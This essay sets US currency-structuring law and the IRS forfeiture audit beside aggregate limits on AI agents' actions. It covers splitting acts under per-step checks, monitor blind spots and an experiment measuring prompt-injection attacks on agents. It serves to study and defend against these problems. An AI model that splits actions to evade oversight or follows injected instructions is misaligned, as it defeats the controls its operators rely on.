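The statute does not define "structure", but a Treasury regulation does. The Second Circuit quotes it at length in *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), and the FFIEC manual gives its current location in the code. Under the regulation, a person structures by conducting or attempting cash transactions, alone, with others or on their behalf, for the purpose of evading the reports. The transactions can be of any amount, at any number of institutions and on any number of days. Breaking a sum of more than $10,000 into smaller ones is only one example, and the total need not pass $10,000 at any one institution on any one day.

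This definition is deliberately far broader than the bank's aggregation rule. *Overview*, part of an IRS manual, says the definition covers transactions over several days and at several institutions only if their purpose is evasion, and is not meant to expand what banks must report.

Structuring does not require a single sum to split. In *United States v. Paul* (1994), the Eleventh Circuit described the law as aimed at people who divide a "cash hoard". Casey Lee Paul had exchanged a $74,500 cashier's check for eight smaller ones so that he could withdraw the money in unreported amounts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Sperrazza* (2016) recounts a later defendant's argument that a cash hoard was a requirement, and that the indictment was defective because it did not allege that he had ever held one. A divided panel of the same court rejected Dr. Sperrazza's argument and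 held that a series of smaller transactions can be structuring without a cash hoard.

The foundation, an advocacy group, also states that a single cash transaction below $10,000 cannot be structuring. This seems to conflict with the regulation's phrase "one or more transactions", unless the phrase is meant for someone who brings part of a larger sum to the bank and holds back the rest. The Senate committee did set a limit on the offence, under which someone who divides $2,000 into four $500 transactions does not commit it, because the whole $2,000 would not have been reportable.

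### Waldemar Ratzlaf's casino debt

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash and said he did not want a written report of the payment. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions over $10,000 but could take a cashier's check for the full amount without reporting it. The casino then provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks.

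The banks had the same reporting duty, so Ratzlaf bought $9,500 checks, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife asked for two checks, and when staff said they would have to file a report, the couple cancelled the purchase. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had structured the transactions to avoid the banks' reports, but said in his defence that he did not know structuring was illegal. At the time, the penalty for structuring came from a general section that applied to anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. The trial judge told the jury that it did not matter whether Ratzlaf knew the law against structuring, and the jury convicted him.

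The Supreme Court reversed five to four in January 1994. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the reports, so "willfully" had to add a further requirement, that the defendant knew structuring was unlawful. Appeals courts had read "willfully" that way for other offences under the same penalty section.

She also denied that structuring is so obviously wrong that anyone who does it must know it is a crime. Her main example was a small-business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The government conceded at the hearing that this owner could face prosecution under its reading. Other people might split their deposits because they fear that a bank's reports would attract burglars, or because they want to keep a former spouse from learning how much they have.

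Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought that someone who knows a report is required and deliberately prevents it has acted willfully in the ordinary sense. Ten appeals courts had agreed with him and one had not. He also rejected the comparison with lawful tax avoidance, such as splitting a gift between two calendar years. Tax law is full of thresholds, he wrote, and people who arrange their affairs around them do not undermine its purposes. But someone who evades a currency report leaves the government with none of the information it was supposed to get.

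According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the decision because investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal. The ruling also applied retroactively, and people with earlier convictions petitioned the courts in large numbers. Congress responded that September by giving section 5324 its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully".

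### What prosecutors must prove now

Since the amendment, according to the Second Circuit, the government must prove three things beyond a reasonable doubt:

1. The defendant carried out acts of structuring.
2. The defendant knew that the banks had a legal duty to report cash transactions of more than $10,000.
3. The defendant intended to evade that reporting requirement.

A defendant can now be convicted of structuring without knowing that it is a crime, but not without knowing of the bank's duty to report. In *Baydoun*, a 1993 Sixth Circuit case, a customer brought $16,700 to a bank and heard from the teller that depositing more than $10,000 meant filling out a "form". The customer deposited only $3,000, then the rest in small amounts over the next two days. The teller had not said that the form was a currency transaction report. The judges found no evidence that the customer intended to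 keep anything from the government, and disliking paperwork is not enough to make split deposits structuring.

Few defendants state their purpose, so prosecutors usually infer it from the pattern of deposits. William MacPherson was a New York City police officer who also owned rental property. Between September 2000 and January 2001, he deposited $258,100 in cash at three Staten Island banks in 32 transactions, none above $10,000. On six days he went to all three banks and deposited exactly $9,000 at each.

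Prosecutors suggested that MacPherson had been keeping the money out of reach of someone who was suing him for $2.5 million, and that he returned it to the banks once he had settled the case for $27,000. They did not claim that the money came from crime. No direct evidence showed that he knew of the reporting rule. The jury convicted him, but the trial judge thought the evidence insufficient and acquitted him.

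The appeals court restored the verdict. MacPherson seems to have held the cash for years, so he didn't need to make many deposits, as he would have if he were banking income as he earned it. He could have deposited it all in one visit, but he made 32 deposits, 23 of them between $9,000 and $9,200. The judges held that a jury could infer both knowledge and intent from such a pattern alone. This case also had evidence beyond the pattern. His own bank had filed reports on four large cash withdrawals he made in 1998 and 1999, and a manager testified that she normally filled out the form with the customer across the desk.

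The inference depends on the trouble a person took for no other apparent reason, so it would be weaker for an AI agent, which can divide a task with almost no effort. It can be drawn even when the amounts are not just below the reporting threshold. In *Nersesian*, an earlier case the judges relied on, the defendant and others spent $117,000 in cash on more than a hundred money orders of $1,000 each, at banks all over New York.

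A pattern of deposits can also be too weak to show that someone was trying to avoid reports. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Taylor* (2016), Dewey Taylor owned a liquor store in Buffalo that dealt in cash. Prosecutors identified seven days on which he had made two or three deposits at the same credit union totalling slightly more than $10,000. On May 9, 2008, for example, he put $9,100 into the store's account and $2,000 into his own. But four days later he deposited $15,000 at once, and he made several other single deposits above $10,000 in the same period, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to do.

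The judges upheld Taylor's conviction for conspiring to distribute cocaine but reversed his structuring convictions because, as Money Laundering News reports, the evidence did not show a "pattern of structured transactions". MacPherson was guilty of structuring even though nobody called his money criminal.

The best-known American prosecution had stronger evidence of purpose, because the defendant changed his habits. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, had agreed to pay a man he had sexually abused decades earlier while coaching high-school wrestling. According to the indictment, he first made fifteen withdrawals of $50,000. After bank staff asked him about them in 2012, he began withdrawing less than $10,000 at a time, at least 106 times, for a total of about $952,000. It was too late to prosecute him for the abuse, but he pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015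 and received a fifteen-month prison sentence in 2016.

### Why this is not a rule for joining steps

When a tax court joins steps, or finds that a plan lacks economic substance, it changes how the law describes or treats what the taxpayer did and then recalculates the tax. A court in a structuring case leaves the transactions as they were and has nothing to recalculate. MacPherson was guilty even though none of his 32 deposits required a report. He never made two at the same bank on the same day, so the rule that banks add same-day deposits together did not trigger one.

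The source of the money did not matter either. The judges in *MacPherson* accepted that Congress may have been mainly concerned with criminals' profits, but section 5324 does not mention where the cash comes from. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a conviction based on two transactions on one day, with no allegation that the funds came from crime.

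Purpose also has a different role than in tax law. In *King Enterprises*, the judges looked for a plan in order to decide whether a share purchase and a merger were one transaction. Under section 7701(o), a substantial purpose other than saving tax counts in the taxpayer's favour. In a structuring case, the intent to evade the report is part of the crime, and the defendant's reason for wanting to evade it is no defence. The Eighth Circuit dismissed as immaterial one defendant's claim that he was hiding money from his ex-wife rather than the government.

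This can make guilt depend on a fine distinction. Suppose a shopkeeper deposits $9,000 every evening because she is afraid to leave cash in the shop overnight. She is innocent, even if she knows all about the bank's reports. If she makes the same deposits because she fears that someone will see the reports and burgle her, she commits a felony. Her fear of burglars and the bank's records are the same in both cases.

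### A threshold that anyone can walk under

The best argument for making it an offence to split deposits to avoid a report is in the prosecutor's question in *Anzalone*. A person with $95,000 in cash can avoid every report just by making ten deposits of $9,500. People with something serious to hide have the most reason to make the extra trips, so if splitting were lawful, the reports would mostly concern people with nothing to hide.

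Congress or the Treasury could have tried a stricter aggregation rule instead. A weekly total would have caught the daily buyer of cashier's checks, but it would also have produced reports on many ordinary shops and still missed anyone who used several banks. Lowering the threshold would only have led people to split their cash into smaller amounts. An offence based on purpose covers any interval and any number of banks without requiring more reports on customers who are not trying to avoid them. However, it requires prosecutors to prove a state of mind.

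The objection to this view is that the law imprisons people for avoiding a form. A structurer may owe no tax, have earned the money honestly and have had no duty to report anything. Justice Blackmun answered that structuring deprives the government of information to which it is entitled. But when the deposits fall on different days at different banks, the reporting rules do not entitle the government to any information, and the *Anzalone* judges did not think that avoiding a reporting duty amounted to evading one. Blackmun's distinction between taxes and reports is also less clear than he suggested, because people who split their gifts avoid a reporting duty too.

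Congress can still permit one kind of splitting and punish the other, provided people have a fair chance to learn the difference. The government has done a poor job of giving them that chance. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, but withdrew the proposal the next year. A customer can easily learn about the $10,000 report from a teller without ever hearing that arranging deposits to avoid it is a crime.

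The knowledge requirement in *Ratzlaf* protected such a customer. Justice Blackmun predicted that it would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible, and the dismissals of 1994 partly support his prediction. But the investigators in those cases had not known they would need evidence that defendants knew the law. Justice Ginsburg expected juries to infer that knowledge from conduct, and in *Simon* the Second Circuit allowed a jury to infer it from a stockbroker's elaborate efforts to structure his deposits. Congress removed the requirement before prosecutors had much chance to adapt to it. Forfeiture had never required proof of willfulness, and the government's seizures of money from lawful sources under the same law later led to reforms.

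## What anti-structuring enforcement did to people with lawful money

To imprison a depositor for structuring, a prosecutor must prove to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that the depositor meant to evade a report. The government can take the deposits on weaker proof through civil forfeiture, in which it sues the property instead of charging the owner, in cases with names like *United States of America v. $500,000 in United States Funds*. It has to show only that the money was more likely than not involved in structuring, and it can keep the money without convicting anyone.

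The initial seizure takes even less proof. An IRS agent listed the deposits in a sworn statement. If a judge found probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that a crime may have occurred, the judge issued a warrant, which the agent then served on the bank.

The best evidence of how this worked in practice is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. TIGTA reported that in fiscal years 2012 to 2015 the IRS used civil forfeiture to seize 1,444 assets worth $130.6 million, mainly for structuring. By the end of September 2015 the government had kept $57.5 million and returned $43.7 million, and most of the rest was still pending. State and local agencies that had helped received $24.6 million of what the government kept. An agency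 could ask for up to 80% of a case's proceeds, so local police had a financial interest in these seizures.

### Whose money it was

The auditors started with 431 closed investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the seizure had also closed. They randomly chose 306 and dropped five that did not fit. In another 23, they could not tell where the money came from because the records were sealed, secret or not detailed enough.

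That left 278 cases. In 26 of them, TIGTA found that the money came from a crime such as drug dealing or was involved in one such as bankruptcy fraud. It found no evidence of either in the other 252 (91%), though the IRS had established tax violations in 21 of those. In the remaining 231 cases, the auditors found nothing unlawful apart from the alleged structuring. The owners in those cases lost $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 each.

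Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, shops and gas stations. The 42 private individuals had mostly been moving savings, or money from a loan, gift or inheritance.

Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA obtained warrant applications or similar documents for 235 cases, and 209 of them listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also listed transactions above $10,000, the kind of evidence that helped Dewey Taylor, the Buffalo liquor-store owner, overturn his structuring convictions. In 87 cases the bank had added up a day's deposits and filed a report, so the government had received at least some of the information the owner was supposedly hiding. Investigators had considered an interview with the owner before the seizure in only six cases.

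### How agents treated the owners

Agents usually interviewed the owner after seizing the money, often on the same day and before the owner knew about the seizure. TIGTA read the records of 229 interviews. In 110, the agents mentioned the seizure only at the end, and in 60 they did not mention it at all. In five of the 229, they told the owner about the right to remain silent. The IRS answered that its rule requiring such a warning covered tax investigations, not cases under the banking statute. Agents got most of their evidence of the owner's knowledge and intent from these interviews.

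A convenience store owner who spoke limited English said that agents and local police arrived with search dogs and blocked the doors. He said they told him they had seized his money and loudly instructed him to sign a form giving it up. The IRS denied that he had been in custody. He got all his money back after the Institute for Justice, a legal organisation that campaigns against civil forfeiture, took his case. The auditors concluded that he and another owner appeared to have signed under coercion.

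The outcome could depend very little on the evidence, as two other cases from the same IRS field office show. The owner of a car dealership denied structuring and said the business routinely deposited less than $10,000 at a time. The government alleged that the dealership had structured about $359,000, seized about $262,000 and kept all of it, and the prosecutor agreed not to bring charges. In the other case, the evidence indicated that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit. Agents seized $500,000 and returned $450,000. The gun dealer lost about 5% of the sum in question, while the car dealership lost about 73%.

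In at least 37 cases, the settlement included a promise not to prosecute the owner or refer them for prosecution. The auditors could not tell whether officials had used the threat of charges only to win the civil case, but they thought an owner facing that risk could reasonably give up a good defence. Only one owner in the sample took a forfeiture case to judgment. She won back an account of $59,675.03 because the government had missed a 90-day filing deadline, so no contested civil case in the sample produced a ruling on whether the owner had structured transactions.

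### Which reasons are a defence

In 54 of the 229 interviews, owners explained staying under $10,000 with reasons such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could handle, or the ordinary cost of buying stock. TIGTA found that agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of those 54. In another 30, owners cited reasons such as bank fees, safety, the nuisance of filling out forms, or advice from a friend or bank employee.

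The auditors called all of these explanations reasonable, but not all of them amount to a defence. The crime requires that the owner knew of the bank's reporting duty and intended to evade it, so a useful test is whether the owner would have made the same deposits if banks filed no reports. The answers below are based on that test and the court decisions on intent, assuming the owner is telling the truth.

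| Reason for staying under $10,000 | Is it a defence? |
|---|---|
| Insurance does not cover larger amounts of cash | Yes |
| The deposits were daily takings, or the withdrawals paid for stock | Yes |
| The bank charges a fee for large cash deposits | Yes |
| Carrying more cash is dangerous | Yes |
| The form is a nuisance for the customer or the bank | Only if the customer did not know it was a report the bank had to make |
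| A teller or friend advised it | Not if the customer knew of the report and followed the advice to avoid it |
| A report might lead to a tax audit | No |

The row about paperwork is the most difficult. In *Baydoun*, the customer who avoided a "form" had not heard what the form was. A customer who knows that the bank must report a deposit, and splits it to save the teller ten minutes, intends to evade the report, and the harmless reason is no defence. Some of the explanations that the auditors thought agents should have considered were therefore close to admissions of the offence.

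### How many had done nothing wrong

Lawful money can be structured too, so the 91% figure is not the share of owners who were innocent of structuring. The IRS made this point in its reply to the audit, objecting that the auditors had "incorrectly made this distinction throughout the report".

The interviews come closer to measuring how many owners were innocent. In 141 of the 229, or 62%, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying under $10,000. In the other 88, at least one of these was missing. But someone who stayed under $10,000 because of an insurance limit could truthfully make both admissions without being guilty, and some of the owners who denied everything were presumably lying. The audit therefore shows that a great many of the cases were doubtful, but not how many owners had committed no offence.

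The auditors also did not establish that all 231 owners had paid their taxes. In most of those cases they found no evidence that the IRS had investigated a possible tax crime, and only five of the 301 cases showed signs of an ordinary income tax audit. The IRS has pointed out that people may structure lawfully earned income to hide it from tax. In 39 interviews, the owners acknowledged wanting to keep their transactions from the government, and one said he or she "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar".

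The 91% figure measures how far the seizures departed from the forfeiture programme's purpose, which the IRS manual described as disrupting criminal enterprises and depriving criminals of their property. TIGTA concluded that the IRS had not run the programme consistently with that purpose. Agents could be right that an owner had structured deposits and still be pursuing someone the programme was not meant for.

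The choice of sample may have raised the percentage. The sample left out criminal forfeiture cases, in which the owner has been convicted and other crimes seem more likely, as well as 204 investigations in which the case or the seizure was still open.

The audit also cannot show how well the law works against people hiding crimes. It leaves out drug dealers who split deposits for years without being noticed, and those who stopped using banks because splitting was a crime. It also leaves out lawful depositors whom investigators looked at and left alone, so it cannot be used to estimate an honest shopkeeper's chance of losing an account. A company that reviewed only the AI agent runs its monitor had stopped would have the same gap. It could count the false alarms among those runs, but it would learn nothing about the harmful runs the monitor had let through.

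### The government's case

The government can argue that it needs to act before it knows where the money came from. Cash reports help investigators find crimes and untaxed income, and a rule that protected people who split cash transactions until someone proved an underlying crime would most help those who hid their crimes best. The IRS estimated that underreporting in the cash economy reduced tax revenue by more than $100 billion in 2001. In March 2015 the Attorney General restricted forfeitures but still called the structuring laws critical tools for protecting the financial system.

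The IRS also had a practical reason to seize the money first, since an owner who hears about an investigation can empty the account. And judges had approved warrants in 282 of the 301 sampled cases.

These are good reasons for having the offence and for freezing some accounts quickly, but poor reasons for keeping the money without checking an owner's insurance policy. The judges who approved the warrants had almost never seen the owner's explanation, because agents had not yet asked for one. If the main concern was untaxed income, the obvious next step was a tax audit, but the agency rarely did one.

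People also dispute how much the reports help investigators. *Questions for the Record*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to cut back the reporting system, cites a government finding that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Nobody can tell beforehand which reports an investigator will need, so the low figure is less of an argument against the system than it seems. But it does weaken the claim that every missing report is a serious loss.

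### Narrower powers of seizure

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless a senior official approved the seizure because of exceptional circumstances, which the agency did not define. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and it fell to 22 in fiscal 2015. The auditors reviewed all 28 investigations with structuring seizures in 2015, including six that used criminal forfeiture. They judged the government's actions inconsistent with the new policy in five. In three more they found no evidence that the agency had followed the policy, but the agency disputed those findings.

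From June 2016 the agency also sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. TIGTA wanted it to return the money to the 231 owners in the sample without making them ask, since people whom the government had accused of a felony might not want to contact it again. In nine cases, prosecutors had charged owners of lawful businesses with structuring although there was no evidence of any other crime. The letters did not help these owners, whose businesses included water parks, pharmacies, and coin and stamp dealers.

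An agency can reverse its own policy, so some members of Congress wanted a statute. Money Laundering News (2017) reported that on April 3, 2017, four days after the audit came out, a bipartisan group reintroduced a bill to limit these forfeitures. Congress enacted such a limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if somebody structured it to conceal another crime. Owners can also ask for a prompt court hearing.

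The 2019 limit applies only to seizures by the IRS. The crime is as broad as before, so prosecutors can still charge someone whose money is lawful. Such charges may now be rare. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that compiles federal enforcement data, lists four convictions under section 5324 in fiscal 2026. That count may cover only part of the year and may omit cases in which structuring was not the main charge, so it does not measure how often prosecutors use the law.

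### What banks report as suspicious

The next correction concerned an earlier stage of enforcement, when banks file reports. Besides reporting large cash transactions, banks must file suspicious activity reports on transactions that may involve a crime, and investigators use both kinds of report to choose their cases. A bank that reports every $9,500 deposit as suspicious gives investigators a long list of people who may only be depositing a shop's lawful earnings.

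In October 2025, FinCEN and other regulators issued guidance on when banks must report possible structuring. A bank need not file a report unless it has information that the customer designed the transactions to evade the reporting rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). The duty applies to transactions of at least $5,000 when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that purpose, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*. A bank also does not have to review a customer separately after filing a report, according to the version of the guidance published by NCUA (2025), the federal regulator of credit unions.

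The guidance explains existing duties without changing them. A bank may still report a deposit just below the $10,000 threshold, and a compliance officer who worries about missing a criminal has little reason not to. Anthony (2026) testified to Congress for the Cato Institute the following May that transactions below the threshold were among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports.

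### A threshold that inflation has lowered

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to a 2024 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, *Currency Transaction Reports*, the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. A rule about unusually large sums of cash now applies to a busy restaurant's takings, so more honest people have deposits close to the threshold. GAO also found that the number of reports had risen by about 62% since fiscal 2002.

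If the threshold were higher, many of these businesses would no longer make deposits close to it. In an earlier study, GAO cited a FinCEN estimate that doubling the threshold would have cut the number of reports in 2018 by 65%, but the groups GAO consulted were divided on the idea.

Several proposals were under discussion in 2026. According to Senator Kennedy's office (*Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025), the Senate bill to raise the threshold to $30,000 would also raise the minimum amounts for suspicious activity reports, from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000. A House committee approved its own bill 30 to 24 in January, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. The committee's version, *H.R. 1799* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was on the House calendar by March.

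In July, members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the threshold. She said Treasury officials might act, although their related rule proposal did not include an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still only considering an increase, according to PYMNTS.

That same month, FinCEN was lowering the reporting threshold for certain money services businesses near the border in Texas and New Mexico, which had to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000 (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). The structuring statute also covers special reporting orders of this kind, so the Senate committee's example of harmless splitting, $2,000 divided into four payments of $500, could be an offence at these businesses.

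## Whether adding up an AI agent's acts is enough

Many of the mistakes in the forfeiture cases came from guessing why a depositor had stayed under $10,000. An aggregation rule avoids that guess because it depends only on the total. It suits AI agents well because the software around an agent can record each purchase or message as it happens. A company can then enforce a limit without working out what the agent was trying to do.

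Adding up an agent's acts is enough when the harm depends on the total amount. If a company can afford only $250 of office supplies a day, spending $270 does the same harm whether the agent split one order or bought three unrelated things. A total works less well when it is a proxy for something other than the amount, or when nobody can tell which acts to count.

### A missing total and an early check

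Kurady and colleagues call the general problem a compositional policy violation. Their definition has three conditions:

- Each check looks at one step and applies a policy written for that step.
- Every step does its job correctly under that policy.
- The steps together break a policy that covers the whole task.

Nothing has malfunctioned in such a run, so a search for the faulty component will not find one.

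Two of the paper's four types of violation concern thresholds. In a "cumulative sum violation", the system doesn't track the total. An agent that makes three $90 purchases in a day stays under the $100 limit on each purchase but exceeds the $250 daily limit by $20.

In "threshold laundering", the system does check the total, but too early. In the example, an insurer requires a manager's review before it quotes a price for any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the check sends the account to automatic quoting. A second document then adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000, but the check has already run, and the system quotes a price without a manager's review. The name suggests deceit, though nobody in the example hides anything.

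The two failures need different repairs. The purchasing system needs a new check, a running total for that check to use, and a way to assign each purchase to the right buyer. The insurer already has the right check and only needs to rerun it on the final figures, which takes one recalculation and one comparison.

The insurer could instead run its check last. Kurady and colleagues reply that this works for one quantity but not for several that settle at different times, such as losses, premium and exposure. That seems too strong, because their own fix is to recheck the account as it stands when the insurer commits to it, and the insurer could recheck all three quantities then. Their reply is more convincing if the insurer makes several commitments along the way. The US Supreme Court faced a harder timing problem in *Gordon*, where it would not let a 1961 tax bill depend on share transfers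 that might never happen. An insurer, by contrast, can hold back the quote until the documents are in.

Neither repair requires asking about purpose. The insurer wants a manager to see accounts with heavy losses, whether the second document was late by accident or on purpose.

Three of the paper's four authors give addresses at runctrl.ai, a company in this business. The paper proposes a taxonomy and a detector design but reports no experiment, so it cannot show how often agents fail in these ways.

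### Writing a rule over an agent's history

A company can still check actions one at a time, before they happen, if each check can also consult the agent's history. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal definition of such a rule. They call the agent's record a path, and they write each policy *j* as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the agent's next action would break the policy. It depends on four inputs:

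- A is the agent, including details such as its owner and registered purpose.
- P_i is the path so far: the steps s_1 to s_i, each with its type, input and output.
- s* is the action the agent proposes to take next. Its output is still unknown.
- Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, for facts that no single path contains.

The $250 limit is easy to write in this form. The function adds the price in s* to the prices of the purchases in P_i and returns 1 if the total exceeds $250 and 0 otherwise. After two purchases of $90, a third at the same price would bring the total to $270, so the function returns 1 and the system can stop the purchase before the agent makes it. If several agents share the limit, the function has to take the earlier purchases from Σ.

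Ordinary access control is a special case of the function. It ignores the path and checks only whether this agent may make purchases at all. Instructions in a prompt are not a case of the function, because they make a bad path less likely without checking whether the agent has taken one.

Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor can then reproduce any decision, and a developer can test a rule on examples before using it. This answers much of the complaint that defenders of legal form make against judges who join steps, which is that taxpayers can't be certain how a judge will see a series of transactions.

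For most rules, the system can keep a few running values, such as the amount spent so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path before every action.

The paper is conceptual, and at least two of its authors work at Kyvvu, which is building such a system. That system treats its scores as signs of seriousness, not as probabilities, because nobody yet has enough labelled records to say how often a score of 0.7 corresponds to a real violation. This hardly matters for a spending limit, where the score is always 0 or 1. Deciding what to count is harder, and the formula leaves that to the organisation.

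### What limits on totals added in an experiment

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on totals with working agents, using a system built at the AI company Perplexity with researchers from Purdue and Rutgers. Some limits come from the user's request, such as "at most three emails". Others come from earlier runs of similar tasks and cap the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes.

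The system blocks any action that would exceed a limit the user set. When an agent passes a limit based on earlier runs, the system instead holds the action, asks the agent whether the user's request requires it, and raises the limit by half, for example from 20 calls to 30. Passing this second kind of limit therefore only prompts an inquiry, although the agent itself answers the question.

The main experiments looked at attacks in which outsiders hide instructions in material an agent reads. The researchers switched on the controls one group at a time. The table gives the results on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks.

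| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Limits on single actions, from the user's request | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| The above, and totals from the user's request | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| The above, and a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| The above, and totals based on earlier runs | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Limits on single actions accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Adding limits on totals, based on the user's request, then cut the remaining successful attacks by more than half, with no measured harm to ordinary tasks. On a second set of tasks, from telecommunications, limits on totals helped much less. Those based on the user's request lowered the rate of successful attacks from 17.2% to 14.7%, and those based on earlier runs left the rate unchanged at 6.4%.

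In the last row of the table, the final reduction comes with a drop in ordinary tasks completed, from 70.0% to 63.3%. The margin of error on the lower figure is about 12 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. It is also doubtful that the totals caused the drop, because the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks when Du and colleagues tightened the limits and slightly fewer when they loosened them. Over five repeated runs, however, agents under the full system completed an average of 61.7% of ordinary tasks, against 69.3% for unprotected agents, so the controls together probably do reduce the number of tasks completed. All the AgentDyn figures come from GPT-4.1, a model several generations behind OpenAI's latest, and newer agents may behave differently.

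A smaller test shows why ignoring purpose can help. The researchers gave an agent 12 web tasks that each needed a missing page. Without protection, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of the runs, mostly by searching parts of a website that the user had not asked it to visit. In 18 other tasks, where a website refused requests because it had received too many, the unprotected agent did something unsafe in 11.1% of the runs. With the full system, both figures fell to zero, and the agent still completed every task when the websites worked normally. Nobody had attacked the agent or planned any harm. Each further attempt looked like a reasonable response to an error, and only the number of attempts was unusual. But the test covered the full system, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from adding up the agent's acts.

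### Whose acts to add up

Before a company can enforce a limit on a total, it has to decide whose acts count toward it. Suppose an office runs two purchasing agents under the rule "total daily spending may not exceed $250," and each agent spends $250 in a day. The rule doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each agent, the office or the company, so it is unclear whether their combined $500 breaks it.

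Banks have the same difficulty, since their aggregation rule covers only one bank and one business day. The problem is likely to be worse for agents, because a depositor who wants a second bank account has to visit a bank and show identification, while a company can start another copy of an agent in seconds.

Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that their system adds up the wrong groups of acts if one customer appears under several names or accounts. Keeping more detailed records does not help. Someone has to establish that the accounts belong together. That may mean collecting more information about people who have done nothing wrong, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that the record of an agent's actions already contains the sensitive data it is supposed to protect.

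The total also depends on the period over which acts are counted. Du and colleagues count from when an agent receives a request until it finishes the task, so a user who splits the same work into two requests appears to get two allowances. A longer period would catch this, but it would also add together more unrelated work.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. Kaptein and colleagues think that some facts about the second agent's work should pass back to the first, including how sensitive the data was. They leave open whether the second agent's violations should count against the first. It seems fairly clear that money the second agent spends should count, because a buyer who sends an assistant to the shop has still spent the money. It is less clear whether the second agent's steps should count toward a limit on the number of steps, since delegating a task may be the most sensible way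 to do it.

Even a company that has chosen the right group can get the sum wrong if its agents act at the same time. Suppose the agents have spent $200 and two of them each propose a $40 purchase. Both read the same record, calculate a total of $240, and go ahead, which brings the actual total to $280. Kyvvu's system updates its shared record after a short delay, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents are active. The company can make the agents wait for one another, but this slows them down.

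These problems are manageable inside one company, which owns the agents and the records. They are much harder when a supplier's agent deals with a customer's agent, because neither company can see the other's records. To add up both agents' acts, the companies would have to agree on what to disclose and who is liable for a mistake.

### Acts that have no common unit

Dollars can be added together, but many harmful combinations involve acts of different kinds. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent reads a customer database and then sends an email outside the company. Counting these acts gives one database read and one email, neither of which is remarkable. The danger depends on the order, because an email sent first cannot contain what the agent has yet to read.

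A rule applied to the agent's history can cover this case without adding anything up. One of their policies gives each source of data a sensitivity level and scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive source the agent has used so far. That works well for a single secret file. But because the policy uses the highest level rather than a sum, a hundred mildly sensitive records score the same as one, even if the hundred records together identify a person.

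RATION limits each quantity separately, so an agent can approach every limit at once without exceeding any. Kurady and colleagues describe a loan application in which the income, the amount requested and the ratio of debt to income each pass a separate test, but a combined risk score would have sent the application to a person. Lenders can calculate such a score because they have long records of which loans went unpaid. A company that wanted one score for its agents would have to decide, with little evidence, how many emails are as bad as one deleted file.

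Even when it is clear what unit to count, people can disagree about what qualifies as one. Kurady and colleagues imagine an insurer that sends any application with three or more "material exceptions" to a more senior person. An application starts with four. One component resolves an address mismatch, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third decides that a discrepancy in floor area is too small to matter. One exception is left, so the application is not sent to the more senior person. Each component was authorized to make its decision, and the final check counted correctly.

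They propose recounting from the original documents. This helps if a component has made a plain error, such as deleting a real loss as a duplicate. But if the question is whether a discrepancy is "material", whoever recounts has to make the same kind of judgment. Kurady and colleagues point out that a second language model may repeat the first one's reasoning, in which case the recount confirms the mistake. Using a total therefore avoids disputes about purpose, but can still lead to disputes about classification.

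### Unrelated acts in the same total

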